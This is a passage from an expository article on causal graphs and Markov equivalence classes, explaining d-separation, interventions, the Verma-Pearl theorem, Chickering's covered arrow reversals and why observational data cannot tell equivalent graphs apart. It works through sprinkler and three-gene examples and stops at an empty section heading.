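# Markov equivalence classes and the limits of inferring causes from observational data

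## Causal graphs and the independencies they imply

Much of causal inference, the study of how to find out what causes what, now uses causal graphs. These diagrams have one point for each variable and an arrow from X to Y wherever X directly causes Y. Graphs with different arrows can imply the same statistical independencies among their variables. A Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs that imply the same set of independencies. Without experiments or further assumptions, observational data can at best narrow down the possible graphs to one such class.

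*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) begins with a correlation of 0.69 between countries' chocolate consumption per head and their Nobel laureates per head. Chocolate may be good for the brain, countries may celebrate their prizes with chocolate, or national wealth may pay for both research and sweets. Whoever drew the plot may also have kept only the countries that lay near a line. Correlation, unlike causation, is symmetric, so the figure of 0.69 fits all of these explanations equally well.

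### Joint distributions and conditional independence

The joint distribution of a set of variables gives the probability of each combination of their values. Written as a table, it has eight rows for three coins and 1,024 for ten yes-or-no variables. The full table is enough to compute every average, correlation and regression coefficient involving those variables.

Two variables X and Y are independent when learning Y doesn't change the probabilities of X, so that P(x | y) = P(x), where the bar means "given". They are conditionally independent given Z, which can be one variable or a set of them, when learning Y doesn't change the probabilities of X for someone who already knows Z. In that case P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for every y and z that can occur together. For example, a barometer reading and the afternoon's rain are dependent, but someone who knows the actual air pressure learns nothing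 more about the rain from the reading. Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, researchers also say that Z "screens off" X from Y.

Marginal and conditional independence do not imply each other. Two variables can be dependent but become independent given Z, as with the barometer. Less intuitively, two independent variables can become dependent given Z.

### From arrows to factors

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables and arrows between them, with no path of arrows leading from a variable back to itself. The parents of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X, and its descendants are those reachable from X by following arrows forwards. On the causal reading, parents are direct causes and descendants are effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables, since adding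 a variable between a direct cause and its effect may make the cause indirect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a garden sprinkler as his running example in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl 2009). Four of his variables are enough here. The season influences whether it rains. It also influences whether the sprinkler is on, because the owner sets the sprinkler in advance according to the season. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet. The graph is a diamond, with season at the top and wet pavement at the bottom.

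A DAG splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all the variables before it, whatever their order. The graph shortens these conditions by removing rain from the sprinkler's factor and season from the pavement's. Suppose the season is either dry or rainy and the other variables are yes or no. The full table has 16 entries that sum to one, so an arbitrary distribution takes 15 numbers to specify. The four factors take 1, 2, 2 and 4 numbers, or nine in all. Nine numbers are too few to specify most distributions over these variables, so the graph restricts which distributions are possible.

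A DAG can factorise a distribution without describing its causes. Pearl points out that one could put the variables in a non-causal order, with the state of the pavement before the season, and still construct a DAG that factorises the same distribution. Some of its arrows would then run from effects to causes. The causal reading adds the idea that each factor describes a separate mechanism, which someone could alter without changing the others.

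### Chain, fork and collider

Two arrows can join three variables in a row in three ways, and these account for almost all the independencies that a larger graph implies.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, X influences Z through Y. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of a light switch, the circuit it closes and the bulb. X and Z are normally dependent, but they are independent given Y. This follows from the factorisation of the joint distribution, P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y). Dividing it by P(x, y), which is P(x) P(y | x), leaves P(z | x, y) = P(z | y). The book also explains the independence without algebra. Among cases where Y has a particular value, X still varies, but only because other influences on Y offset its effect on Y, and Z responds to those influences only through Y.

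In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable is a common cause, like the season in the sprinkler graph. Rain and sprinkler are dependent because both depend on the season. The joint distribution is P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y), and dividing by P(y) gives P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) P(z | y), so X and Z are again independent given Y. A fork therefore implies the same independence as a chain, and the textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* concludes from this that observational data cannot distinguish them.

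In a collider, X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent but generally become dependent once we condition on Y, the reverse of what happens in a chain or fork. The simplest example is two fair coins and a bell that rings when they match, which IssaRice credits to Pearl in *Belief propagation two coins and a bell example*.

| Left coin | Right coin | Bell | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | rings | 1/4 |
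| heads | tails | silent | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | silent | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | rings | 1/4 |

The two coins are independent, but they become completely dependent once we know whether the bell rang. Someone who sees only that the left coin landed heads learns nothing about the right coin, whose chance of heads is still one half. If they also heard the bell, only the top and bottom rows remain possible, so the right coin must be heads. If the bell stayed silent, the right coin must be tails.

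The coins become dependent when the bell rings because we are sorting the tosses by an outcome that depended on both coins, not because one coin affects the other. The same effect can appear in ordinary data. The Oxford lecture notes *Directed Graphical Models* give the example of an elite "Yarvard University" that admits people for either academic or sporting ability. Even if the two abilities are unrelated in the population, they will be negatively associated among Yarvard's students, because a student who is bad at sport probably got in on academic merit. Statisticians call this selection bias or Berkson's paradox. It could also produce a correlation in a plot of chocolate and Nobel prizes if someone had chosen the countries by where they fell on the plot.

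### d-separation

Larger graphs contain many paths between two variables, with chains, forks and colliders mixed along them. d-separation (the d is for "directional") is the rule that combines them. A path here is any route along the arrows that visits no variable twice, regardless of which way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path passes through a member of Z that is not a collider on that path;
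- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Z can be empty, in which case no variables are conditioned on.

In the diamond, rain and sprinkler are connected by one path with a fork at season and another with a collider at the wet pavement. When Z is empty, the collider blocks its path but the fork leaves the other open, so the graph does not imply that rain and sprinkler are independent. Adding season to Z blocks the open path, which makes the two variables d-separated. Adding the pavement as well opens the collider path, so they are no longer d-separated. Among dry-season days on which the pavement is wet, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

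Season and wet pavement are the only other pair with no arrow between them. Two chains connect them, one through rain and one through the sprinkler, so blocking both chains requires conditioning on both rain and sprinkler. The diamond therefore implies exactly two conditional independencies: rain and sprinkler are independent given season, and season and pavement are independent given rain and sprinkler.

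Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, work through the same diamond with a fifth variable below the bottom one. In the sprinkler story, this variable is whether the pavement is slippery. Learning that the pavement is slippery gives indirect evidence that it is wet, so conditioning on slipperiness also opens the path between rain and sprinkler, which is why the rule mentions descendants.

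d-separation can replace a good deal of calculation. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) uses it to predict, from a graph alone, which coefficient in a regression will be zero. In a linear version of the diamond, a regression of wetness on rain, sprinkler and season would give season a coefficient of zero, whatever the strengths of the various influences.

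Verma and Pearl proved in *Causal Networks* that d-separation is sound, meaning that whenever Z d-separates X from Y, they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. Pearl and colleagues report that it is also complete, so no other rule could derive more independencies from the graph. For every DAG, there is some distribution whose conditional independencies are exactly those that d-separation finds. When Z does not d-separate X from Y, they are dependent given Z in almost all, but not all, of the distributions that fit the graph.

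### Seeing and doing

So far the arrows have only summarised a joint distribution, but they also have a causal meaning, which concerns what happens when someone intervenes. Forré and Mooij imagine a thermometer whose needle points up exactly when the sun is up. If an observer sees the needle up, the probability that the sun is up is 1, but if someone pushes the needle up by hand, the probability stays at 0.5.

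Pearl writes do(X=x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside, and P(y | do(X=x)) for the probability of y that results. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into X, because the usual causes of X no longer have any influence on it. In the factorisation, X's own factor disappears and X takes the value x wherever it occurs in the others. Turning the sprinkler on by hand leaves

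P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on).

Some invented numbers show the difference between seeing that the sprinkler is on and turning it on. Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season. The sprinkler is on for 80 per cent of dry-season days and 20 per cent of rainy-season days, and rain falls on 10 per cent of dry-season days and 60 per cent of rainy-season days. If an observer finds the sprinkler on, the probability that the season is dry is 0.8, and the chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 per cent. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so the chance of rain stays at its overall value of 35 per cent.

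Calculating the 35 per cent figure requires knowing which arrow to delete. If the arrow implausibly ran from sprinkler to season instead, the same table of 16 probabilities would give 20 per cent, because the intervention would leave that arrow in place. As Pearl points out, even a complete joint distribution does not determine what interventions would do.

### What counts as observation, and what one must assume

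The argument so far has gone from a known graph to the independencies it implies. Inferring the graph from independencies requires assumptions about how the two are related.

The causal Markov condition is the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. In the diamond, the pavement's wetness must be independent of the season given rain and sprinkler. A distribution satisfies the condition for a causal graph exactly when it factorises according to the graph or, equivalently, when every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution.

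Faithfulness is the converse condition, that the distribution contains no independencies except those the causal graph implies. The coins and the bell violate it. The bell rings half the time when the left coin is heads and half the time when it is tails, so each coin is independent of the bell despite being one of its causes. This independence depends on the coins being exactly fair. If the right coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the bell would ring after 60 per cent of the left coin's heads and 40 per cent of its tails.

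A hidden common cause is an unmeasured variable that influences two or more of the measured ones, and many methods assume there are none. If the garden data left out the season, rain and sprinkler would be dependent even though neither causes the other. Graphs that allow for hidden common causes join such a pair with a double-headed arrow.

"Observational statistics" means the joint distribution of the measured variables and anything that can be computed from it, assuming the distribution is known as exactly as one likes. Correlations, regression coefficients and risk ratios are all observational statistics. The 35 per cent chance of rain after someone turns on the sprinkler is not, because computing it requires a causal graph as well as the distribution. Real investigators know the distribution much less exactly. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell consider 45 observations of four yes-or-no variables,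 about three for each combination of values, and some combinations may never appear. Assuming exact knowledge sets this difficulty aside, and whatever remains unknown under that assumption would stay unknown with a larger sample.

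## Markov equivalence: different arrows, same independencies

Two DAGs over the same variables are Markov equivalent, and belong to the same Markov equivalence class, if they imply the same conditional independencies. That is, any set of variables that d-separates X from Y in one graph also d-separates them in the other.

The smallest example has two variables. Neither X → Y nor X ← Y implies any independencies, so they are equivalent. With three variables, only some arrangements of arrows are equivalent.

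### One table, three graphs

Suppose X, Y and Z record whether each of three genes is active in a cell, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, give gene regulation as a case where nobody knows the graph in advance and researchers have to learn it from data. The numbers in this example are fictional:

- P(X=1) = 0.5
- P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2
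- P(Z=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(Z=1 | Y=0) = 0.3

If the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, these five numbers determine the joint distribution. For example, all three genes are active in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 of cells.

| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
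| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Now take the point of view of someone who has only the table. They could begin with Y, which is active in 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.5 of cells. X is active in 80 per cent of those cells (0.40 out of 0.50) and in 20 per cent of the rest. They could equally begin with Z, which is active in 0.6 of cells. Y is active in 75 per cent of those (0.45 out of 0.60) and in 12.5 per cent of the rest (0.05 out of 0.40). Each starting point leads to a factorisation with its own graph:

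- X → Y → Z: P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y), with P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | x) = 0.8 or 0.2, and P(Z=1 | y) = 0.9 or 0.3.
- X ← Y → Z: P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y), with P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | y) = 0.8 or 0.2, and P(Z=1 | y) = 0.9 or 0.3.
- X ← Y ← Z: P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y), with P(Z=1) = 0.6, P(Y=1 | z) = 0.75 or 0.125, and P(X=1 | y) = 0.8 or 0.2.

In each pair, the first number is for an active parent and the second for an inactive one. All three products reproduce all eight entries. For the top row, the chain and the fork both give 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the reversed chain gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36. The chain and the fork use the same five values only because X and Y happen to be active equally often.

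*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) makes the same conversion in symbols. By Bayes' law, P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y), so anyone who has the numbers for one of these graphs can calculate the numbers for the others. The conversion to the reversed chain also requires X to be independent of Z given Y, because the reversed chain's last factor, P(x | y), leaves out Z. In the table, among cells with Y active, X is active in 80 per cent whether Z is active (0.36 out of 0.45) or not (0.04 out of 0.05).

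The two arrows on the line X – Y – Z can point in four ways, and the fourth is the collider, X → Y ← Z. It factorises the joint distribution as P(x) P(z) P(y | x, z). Summing over Y leaves P(x) P(z), whatever P(y | x, z) is, because that factor sums to one. The share of cells with both X and Z active would therefore have to be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, but in the table it is 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. So the collider cannot fit the table, even though it has six adjustable numbers and each of the other graphs has only five.

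Two graphs can fit the same table without being equivalent, though. If we add an arrow from X to Z in the chain, the resulting triangle can generate any distribution over the three variables, including this one, where the extra arrow would make no difference. The triangle implies no independencies, so it is not equivalent to the chain, and the faithfulness assumption rules it out here because X and Z are independent given Y. Under both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, only the chain, the fork and the reversed chain remain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for the same pattern of dependencies.

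### Same table, different interventions

Suppose a biologist now switches gene Y on in every cell, which is the intervention do(Y=1). The three graphs give three different predictions.

| Graph | P(X=1) after do(Y=1) | P(Z=1) after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the chain, the intervention deletes the arrow from X to Y, so X keeps its usual probability of 0.5, while Z's rises to 0.9 because Y is active. In the fork, Y has no causes, so the intervention deletes no arrows. Both X and Z respond, and the result is the same as in cells where Y was already active. In the reversed chain, the intervention deletes the arrow from Z to Y. X's probability rises to 0.8, but Z's stays at 0.6 because Z is a cause of Y, not an effect.

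The difference would matter to someone who wanted to activate Z. Under the chain or the fork, switching on Y raises the share of cells with Z active from 60 to 90 per cent. Under the reversed chain, switching on Y does not change that share, although Y and Z are just as strongly correlated.

Not every intervention would separate all three graphs. If the biologist switches on X instead, the chain predicts that Z will be active in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of cells. The fork and the reversed chain both predict no change in Y or Z, since X has no effects in either. Squires and Uhler use these three graphs to show this, and *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) warns more generally that some members of a class may remain indistinguishable after an intervention.

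### Equivalent distributions and equivalent causes

Some authors define equivalence by distributions rather than independencies. Verma and Pearl call two DAGs equivalent if any joint distribution obtained by choosing numbers for one DAG's factors can also be obtained by choosing numbers for the other's, and vice versa. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses much the same definition. In *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, Solus (2026) calls the problem of determining when two graphs can generate the same distributions "model distinguishability".

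Markov equivalence can be defined as implying the same independencies or as generating the same distributions, and the two definitions agree as long as each factor can be any conditional distribution. A distribution factorises according to a graph exactly when it has all the independencies the graph implies, so two graphs that imply the same independencies can generate the same distributions. Conversely, graphs that imply different independencies generate different sets of distributions. Suppose some set S d-separates X from Y in graph G but not in graph H. Because d-separation is complete, H can generate a distribution in which X and Y are dependent given S, and G cannot generate this distribution.

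The two definitions also agree for linear Gaussian models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. If X and Y in such a model each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6, then Y = 0.6X + noise and X = 0.6Y + noise both fit, each with a noise variance of 0.64. In both equations the noise is normal and independent of the other variable on the right-hand side, so there is no reason in the distribution to prefer one direction.

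Under other restrictions on the factors, graphs with the same independencies can generate different sets of distributions. *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman and Geiger, 2021) gives the example of yes-or-no variables whose probabilities follow a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), with each parent adding a fixed amount to the curve's input. Because of such differences, assumptions about equations and noise can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow.

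Causal equivalence is a stronger relation than either of these. Two causal graphs with the same joint distribution are causally equivalent if they predict the same result for every intervention. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows that a causal graph and an observational distribution together determine the results of all interventions. So if two graphs in a class share a distribution but predict different results for an intervention, the difference must come from their arrows.

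Two different graphs in a Markov equivalence class always imply different results for some intervention, and so are not causally equivalent, provided every arrow represents a real effect. The graphs must differ in the direction of at least one arrow, with A → B in one and A ← B in the other. Suppose an experimenter sets every variable except B, and then changes only the value of A. In the graph with A → B, the probabilities of B change for at least some settings of the other variables. In the graph with A ← B, they stay the same, because A is not a direct cause of B and cannot affect it through the other variables, which are held fixed.

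Heckerman (1995), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, makes the same distinction between two readings of a graph. If the graph only records independencies, X → Y and X ← Y are the same hypothesis, and assigning them separate probabilities would be a mistake. They are competing hypotheses if the arrows represent causes. Heckerman allows one exception, for variables with a deterministic relation, such as the pressure and volume of a closed system, where each may cause the other.

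Verma and Pearl write in their abstract that two causal models are equivalent if no experiment could distinguish them. This wording can mislead, because the claim is false if "experiment" includes interventions. Switching on gene Y would distinguish all three graphs in the example. Verma and Pearl's formal definition concerns only which probability distributions the models can describe, so "experiment" can only mean further observation of the system running as usual.

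### The theorem of Verma and Pearl

Checking equivalence directly from the definition is laborious. Ten variables make 45 pairs, and any subset of the other eight variables might separate a given pair, so there are 45 × 256 = 11,520 possible independencies to compare. Verma and Pearl's theorem replaces the comparison with an inspection of the arrows:

**Two DAGs belong to the same Markov equivalence class exactly when they share both their skeleton and their v-structures.**

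A graph's skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed, so it shows only which variables are adjacent, or joined by an arrow. A v-structure is a collider, A → C ← B, in which A and B are not adjacent. Verma and Pearl call the middle variable an "uncoupled head-to-head node".

The chain, the fork and the reversed chain all have the skeleton X – Y – Z and no v-structures, so by the theorem they belong to the same class. The collider has the same skeleton but a v-structure at Y, so it is the only member of its class.

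A collider whose parents are adjacent does not count as a v-structure. For example, the graph with arrows X → Y, Z → Y and X → Z has the same skeleton as the graph with arrows X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. Neither has a v-structure, so they are equivalent, even though Y is a collider only in the first. Neither implies any independencies. More generally, as Heckerman and Geiger note, all DAGs on the same variables in which every pair is adjacent belong to the same class.

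Verma and Pearl's proof uses two lemmas. The first is that **two variables are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them.** It is easy to see that adjacent variables can't be d-separated, because the arrow between them is a path with no variables in the middle, so conditioning on other variables cannot block it.

For the other half, suppose A and B are not adjacent, and condition on all the parents of A and all the parents of B. This blocks every path that leaves A or B through one of its parents. Any path that is still open must leave both A and B along outgoing arrows, so it must contain a collider, where two arrowheads meet. The collider nearest to A is a descendant of A, because all the arrows between them point away from A. For the path to be open, this collider or one of its descendants must be among the parents we condition on, so a directed path runs from the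 collider to A or to B. It cannot run to A, since that would create a cycle, so it runs to B, which makes B a descendant of A. But the same argument from B's end makes A a descendant of B, and both cannot be true in an acyclic graph. So there is no open path, and the parents of A and B separate them.

In the sprinkler graph, this recipe gives the same two separating sets found earlier. The season separates rain from sprinkler, and rain and sprinkler together separate the season from wet pavement.

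The lemma implies that a graph's d-separations alone determine its skeleton, so two graphs with the same d-separations have the same skeleton.

The second lemma does the same for colliders. Suppose C is adjacent to both A and B, but A and B are not adjacent to each other. Then **C is a collider between A and B exactly when no set containing C d-separates them.** If the arrows are A → C ← B, conditioning on C opens that path, whatever else is in the set. If C is not a collider, only conditioning on C blocks the path, so every separating set must include C. By the first lemma, at least one separating set exists.

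Finding one set that separates A from B is therefore enough to determine whether C is a collider, because C is a collider exactly when it is not in that set. In the gene example, {Y} separates X from Z, so Y is not a collider. In the graph of the two coins and the bell, the empty set separates the coins and does not contain the bell, so the bell is a collider.

Together the lemmas prove one direction of the theorem, that equivalent graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. The converse is harder to prove, and Verma and Pearl only outline it. Two graphs with the same skeleton contain the same paths, but a path may be open in only one of them, because colliders with adjacent parents can differ. If nothing is conditioned on, the path X – Y – Z in the two triangles above is blocked where Y is a collider and open where it is not, but the direct arrow from X to Z is an open path in both.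 Verma and Pearl argue by induction that every open path in one graph has a corresponding open path in the other, though it may take a different route.

Squires and Uhler describe another test, which combines the skeleton and the v-structures in a single list. A graph's list contains every set of two or more variables in which one member has all the others among its parents. For the chain, the fork and the reversed chain, the list is {X, Y} and {Y, Z}. For the collider, it also includes {X, Y, Z}, because X and Z are both parents of Y. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when their lists are the same.

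### Reversing one arrow at a time

The theorem makes it easy to check whether two graphs are equivalent, but it does not show how to transform one into the other. Chickering (1995) supplied a method in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*. He calls an arrow A → B covered if A and B have the same parents, apart from A itself. Reversing a single arrow in a DAG produces an equivalent DAG exactly when the arrow is covered.

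A covered arrow A → B can be reversed because the factors for A and B can be rewritten to match A ← B. Let W be the parents that A and B share. The original factors are P(a | w) and P(b | a, w), whose product is P(a, b | w). This also equals P(b | w) P(a | b, w), the product of the factors for A ← B. No other factor changes. Reversing the arrow also cannot create a cycle. A cycle would require a second route along the arrows from A to B, and the last variable before B on that route would be a parent of B. Because the arrow is covered, that variable would also be a parent of A, so the original graph would already have contained a cycle.

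If the arrow is not covered, its reversal always does some damage, and Chickering goes through the cases:

- B has another parent, C, which is not adjacent to A. Then A → B ← C is a v-structure, and reversing the arrow destroys it.
- B has another parent, C, which is an effect of A. Reversing the arrow creates the cycle A → C → B → A.
- A has a parent, C, which is not a parent of B. C and B cannot be adjacent, since an arrow from B to C would complete a cycle in the original graph. The reversal therefore creates a new v-structure, C → A ← B.

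Chickering's main theorem is that reversing covered arrows one at a time can turn any DAG into any other DAG in its equivalence class, with every intermediate graph also in the class. The number of reversals needed equals the number of arrows on which the two DAGs differ, so no arrow has to be reversed more than once.

Chickering's proof includes a procedure for choosing the next arrow to reverse. It lists the variables of the current graph with causes before effects, then finds the earliest variable with an incoming arrow that needs reversing. If there are several such arrows into that variable, it picks the one that starts from the variable latest in the list. Chickering shows that this arrow must be covered, because otherwise the two graphs would differ in a v-structure or one of them would contain a cycle.

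The result also gives a second way to prove the harder half of Verma and Pearl's theorem, without matching up open paths. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) takes this approach. If two DAGs have the same skeleton and v-structures, a sequence of such reversals connects them. Each reversal preserves the set of possible distributions, so the whole sequence does too.

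In the gene example, the arrow X → Y in the chain X → Y → Z is covered, since neither gene has any other parent. Reversing it gives the fork. The arrow Y → Z is not covered in the chain, because X is a parent of Y but not of Z, and reversing it would give the collider. Once X → Y is reversed, Y no longer has a parent, so Y → Z is covered, and reversing it gives the reversed chain. The chain and the reversed chain differ in two arrows, and getting from one to the other takes two reversals, with the fork in between.

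Whether an arrow is covered therefore depends only on the graph it appears in, whereas Chickering calls an arrow "reversible" if it points the other way in some graph in the class. In the chain, Y → Z is reversible, although it cannot be the first arrow reversed. In the collider, neither arrow is covered, because X and Z are both parents of Y but neither is a parent of the other. No arrow can be reversed first, which confirms that the collider's class has no other members.

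Chickering also uses covered reversals to prove that equivalent graphs need the same number of probabilities. Suppose A has r possible values, B has s, and their shared parents have q combinations of values. With A → B, the two factors take (r − 1)q and (s − 1)rq probabilities, for a total of (rs − 1)q. Reversing the arrow swaps r and s, which leaves the total unchanged. For this reason, the chain, the fork and the reversed chain each take five probabilities, so an investigator can't choose among them by preferring the graph that needs the fewest.

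The sprinkler graph works the same way. Rain and sprinkler both point to the wet pavement and are not adjacent, so they form a v-structure, and those two arrows point the same way in every graph in the class. The arrows from season to rain and from season to sprinkler are both covered. Reversing either one alone gives an equivalent graph, but reversing both would create a new v-structure at the season, so the class has three members. One of them contains sprinkler → season → rain, the implausible arrangement that gave a 20 per cent chance of rain after someone turned the sprinkler on.

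## Why more data cannot choose within a class

A biologist who measured a million cells would know the table for the three genes almost exactly, but would still not know whether the chain, the fork or the reversed chain was the true graph. The argument goes like this:

1. Observational data inform us only about the joint distribution.
2. Equivalent DAGs can generate exactly the same distributions, as long as each factor can be any conditional distribution.
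3. Equivalent DAGs therefore fit every data set equally well.
4. So no sample, however large, can tell them apart.

### Where the argument could fail

If the cases are independent draws from one joint distribution, data provide information only about that distribution. Even an unlimited number of draws would reveal only the probability of each combination of values. Data can provide more information if they also record which event came first, or include cases where an experimenter set a variable. Variable names can carry extra information too. Someone who rules out an arrow from the wet pavement to the season is relying on what the words mean rather than on the 16 probabilities.

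In some restricted families, such as the S-shaped curves mentioned earlier, equivalent DAGs can generate different sets of distributions. Geiger and Heckerman (2021), in *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models*, give an example with three yes-or-no variables, every pair adjacent. Under the restriction, each such graph has six adjustable numbers, but an arbitrary distribution needs seven, so each graph can generate only some of the distributions. Reversing an arrow can change which ones it generates.

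Assuming a particular form for the equations may therefore contradict this premise, and it can greatly narrow down the possible graphs. *Consistent Bayesian causal discovery for structural equation models with equal error variances* (2025) proves that if every variable's noise has the same variance, the probability of the true graph tends to 1 as the sample grows.

The two premises imply that the chain and the fork fit any data set equally well. If some parameter values make the data most probable under the chain, there are parameter values for the fork that make the data just as probable, and the reverse also holds. This is true whether the data come from seven cells or seven million, and even if the sample is unrepresentative.

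It is more controversial to conclude from equal fit that no sample can tell the graphs apart. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, object that equal fit only shows that each graph could have produced the table, and one graph might still be more likely to have produced it. That depends on how probable the different tables were under each graph before anyone saw the data, which is a question for Bayesian statistics.

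### What a larger sample does settle

Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. X and Z are both active in 39 per cent of cells. An estimate of this figure from 100 cells will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 cells by about half a point. Under the collider, the figure would be 30 per cent, so a large sample would rule the collider out, though a small one might not. No sample of any size would favour the chain over the fork, because the two make identical predictions about the table.

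Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, ran a simulation that shows uncertainty both about the class and about the graph within it. They generated data from a linear Gaussian chain of four variables, whose equivalence class has four members, and calculated the probability of each of the 543 possible DAGs. The class had a total probability of 0.49 after 1,000 cases and 0.88 after 10,000. Their prior depended only on the number of arrows, so the four members always had equal shares of this total. The probability of the true graph therefore rose from 0.12 to 0.22, and no amount of data could have raised it above 0.25.

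According to the survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), general theorems usually guarantee that probability concentrates on the true class, but do not specify how it is spread among the members. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) points out that the chance of finding the right arrow directions therefore depends on the size of the best-scoring class. If the true graph were the collider, which is alone in its class, enough data could make a biologist almost certain of both arrows.

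### Prior odds that never move

In Bayesian terms, the odds between two graphs after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the graphs' marginal likelihoods. A graph's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data, averaged over all possible values of its parameters and weighted by their prior probability. The maximum likelihood uses only the parameter values that fit the data best.

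Geiger and Heckerman prove that, under certain assumptions, equivalent graphs have equal marginal likelihoods. They start with a single prior over the whole joint distribution and derive from it a prior for the numbers in each graph. Write m(S) for the marginal likelihood of the data on a set of variables S, ignoring the rest. The marginal likelihood of a graph is then a product with one term for each variable, namely m(the variable and its parents) divided by m(its parents). For the three graphs in the gene example, this gives:

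- X → Y → Z: m(X) × m(X,Y)/m(X) × m(Y,Z)/m(Y)
- X ← Y → Z: m(Y) × m(X,Y)/m(Y) × m(Y,Z)/m(Y)
- X ← Y ← Z: m(Z) × m(Y,Z)/m(Z) × m(X,Y)/m(Y)

All three simplify to m(X,Y) × m(Y,Z) / m(Y). The general proof shows that reversing one covered arrow leaves the product unchanged. A sequence of these reversals can turn any member of a class into any other, so all members have the same marginal likelihood.

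Suppose the biologist initially gives the chain a probability of 0.6, the fork 0.3 and the reversed chain 0.1. If the marginal likelihood of the data is m for each graph, the chain's new probability is 0.6m / (0.6m + 0.3m + 0.1m) = 0.6. The m cancels whatever the data are, so the odds of the chain against the reversed chain are still six to one after a million cells. A colleague who started with one third for each graph would also keep those probabilities, so sharing data would not bring the two closer to agreement.

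The data do matter if the biologist also considers the collider. Suppose the biologist gives the collider a prior probability of 0.5 and divides the other half among the three equivalent graphs in the same 6:3:1 ratio. Suppose also that all possible tables of eight probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and that the biologist then sees 100 cells in exactly the proportions of the true table. Those cells are about 1,270 times as probable under each of the equivalent graphs as under the collider.

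| Graph | Before any data | After 100 cells | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.30 | 0.5995 | 0.6 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.15 | 0.2998 | 0.3 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.05 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0 |

The data nearly eliminate the collider, but the ratio among the other three stays at 6 : 3 : 1.

A prior over graphs can therefore favour one member of a class only if it already distinguishes between them. Li and colleagues note that a prior that only penalises arrows does not distinguish between them, because equivalent graphs have the same number of arrows. Xu and Corter (2026), in *KG-SoftMAP*, repeat a warning that priors that treat equivalent graphs differently can push the result towards an arbitrary member. If the biologist had good reasons for the initial 0.6, the final 0.6 is reasonable too, but if the initial figure was a by-product of how some software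 assigns priors, the final one is no better founded, however many cells were measured.

When the arrows represent causes, Geiger and Heckerman's result is weaker than it may look. Their hypotheses concern only independencies, so the chain and the fork count as the same hypothesis and could hardly have different marginal likelihoods. Geiger and Heckerman acknowledge that equivalent causal graphs may need different priors on their parameters. For causal graphs, equal marginal likelihood amounts to the extra assumption that the investigator would expect the same tables whichever way the arrows pointed.

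### Scores that favour one direction

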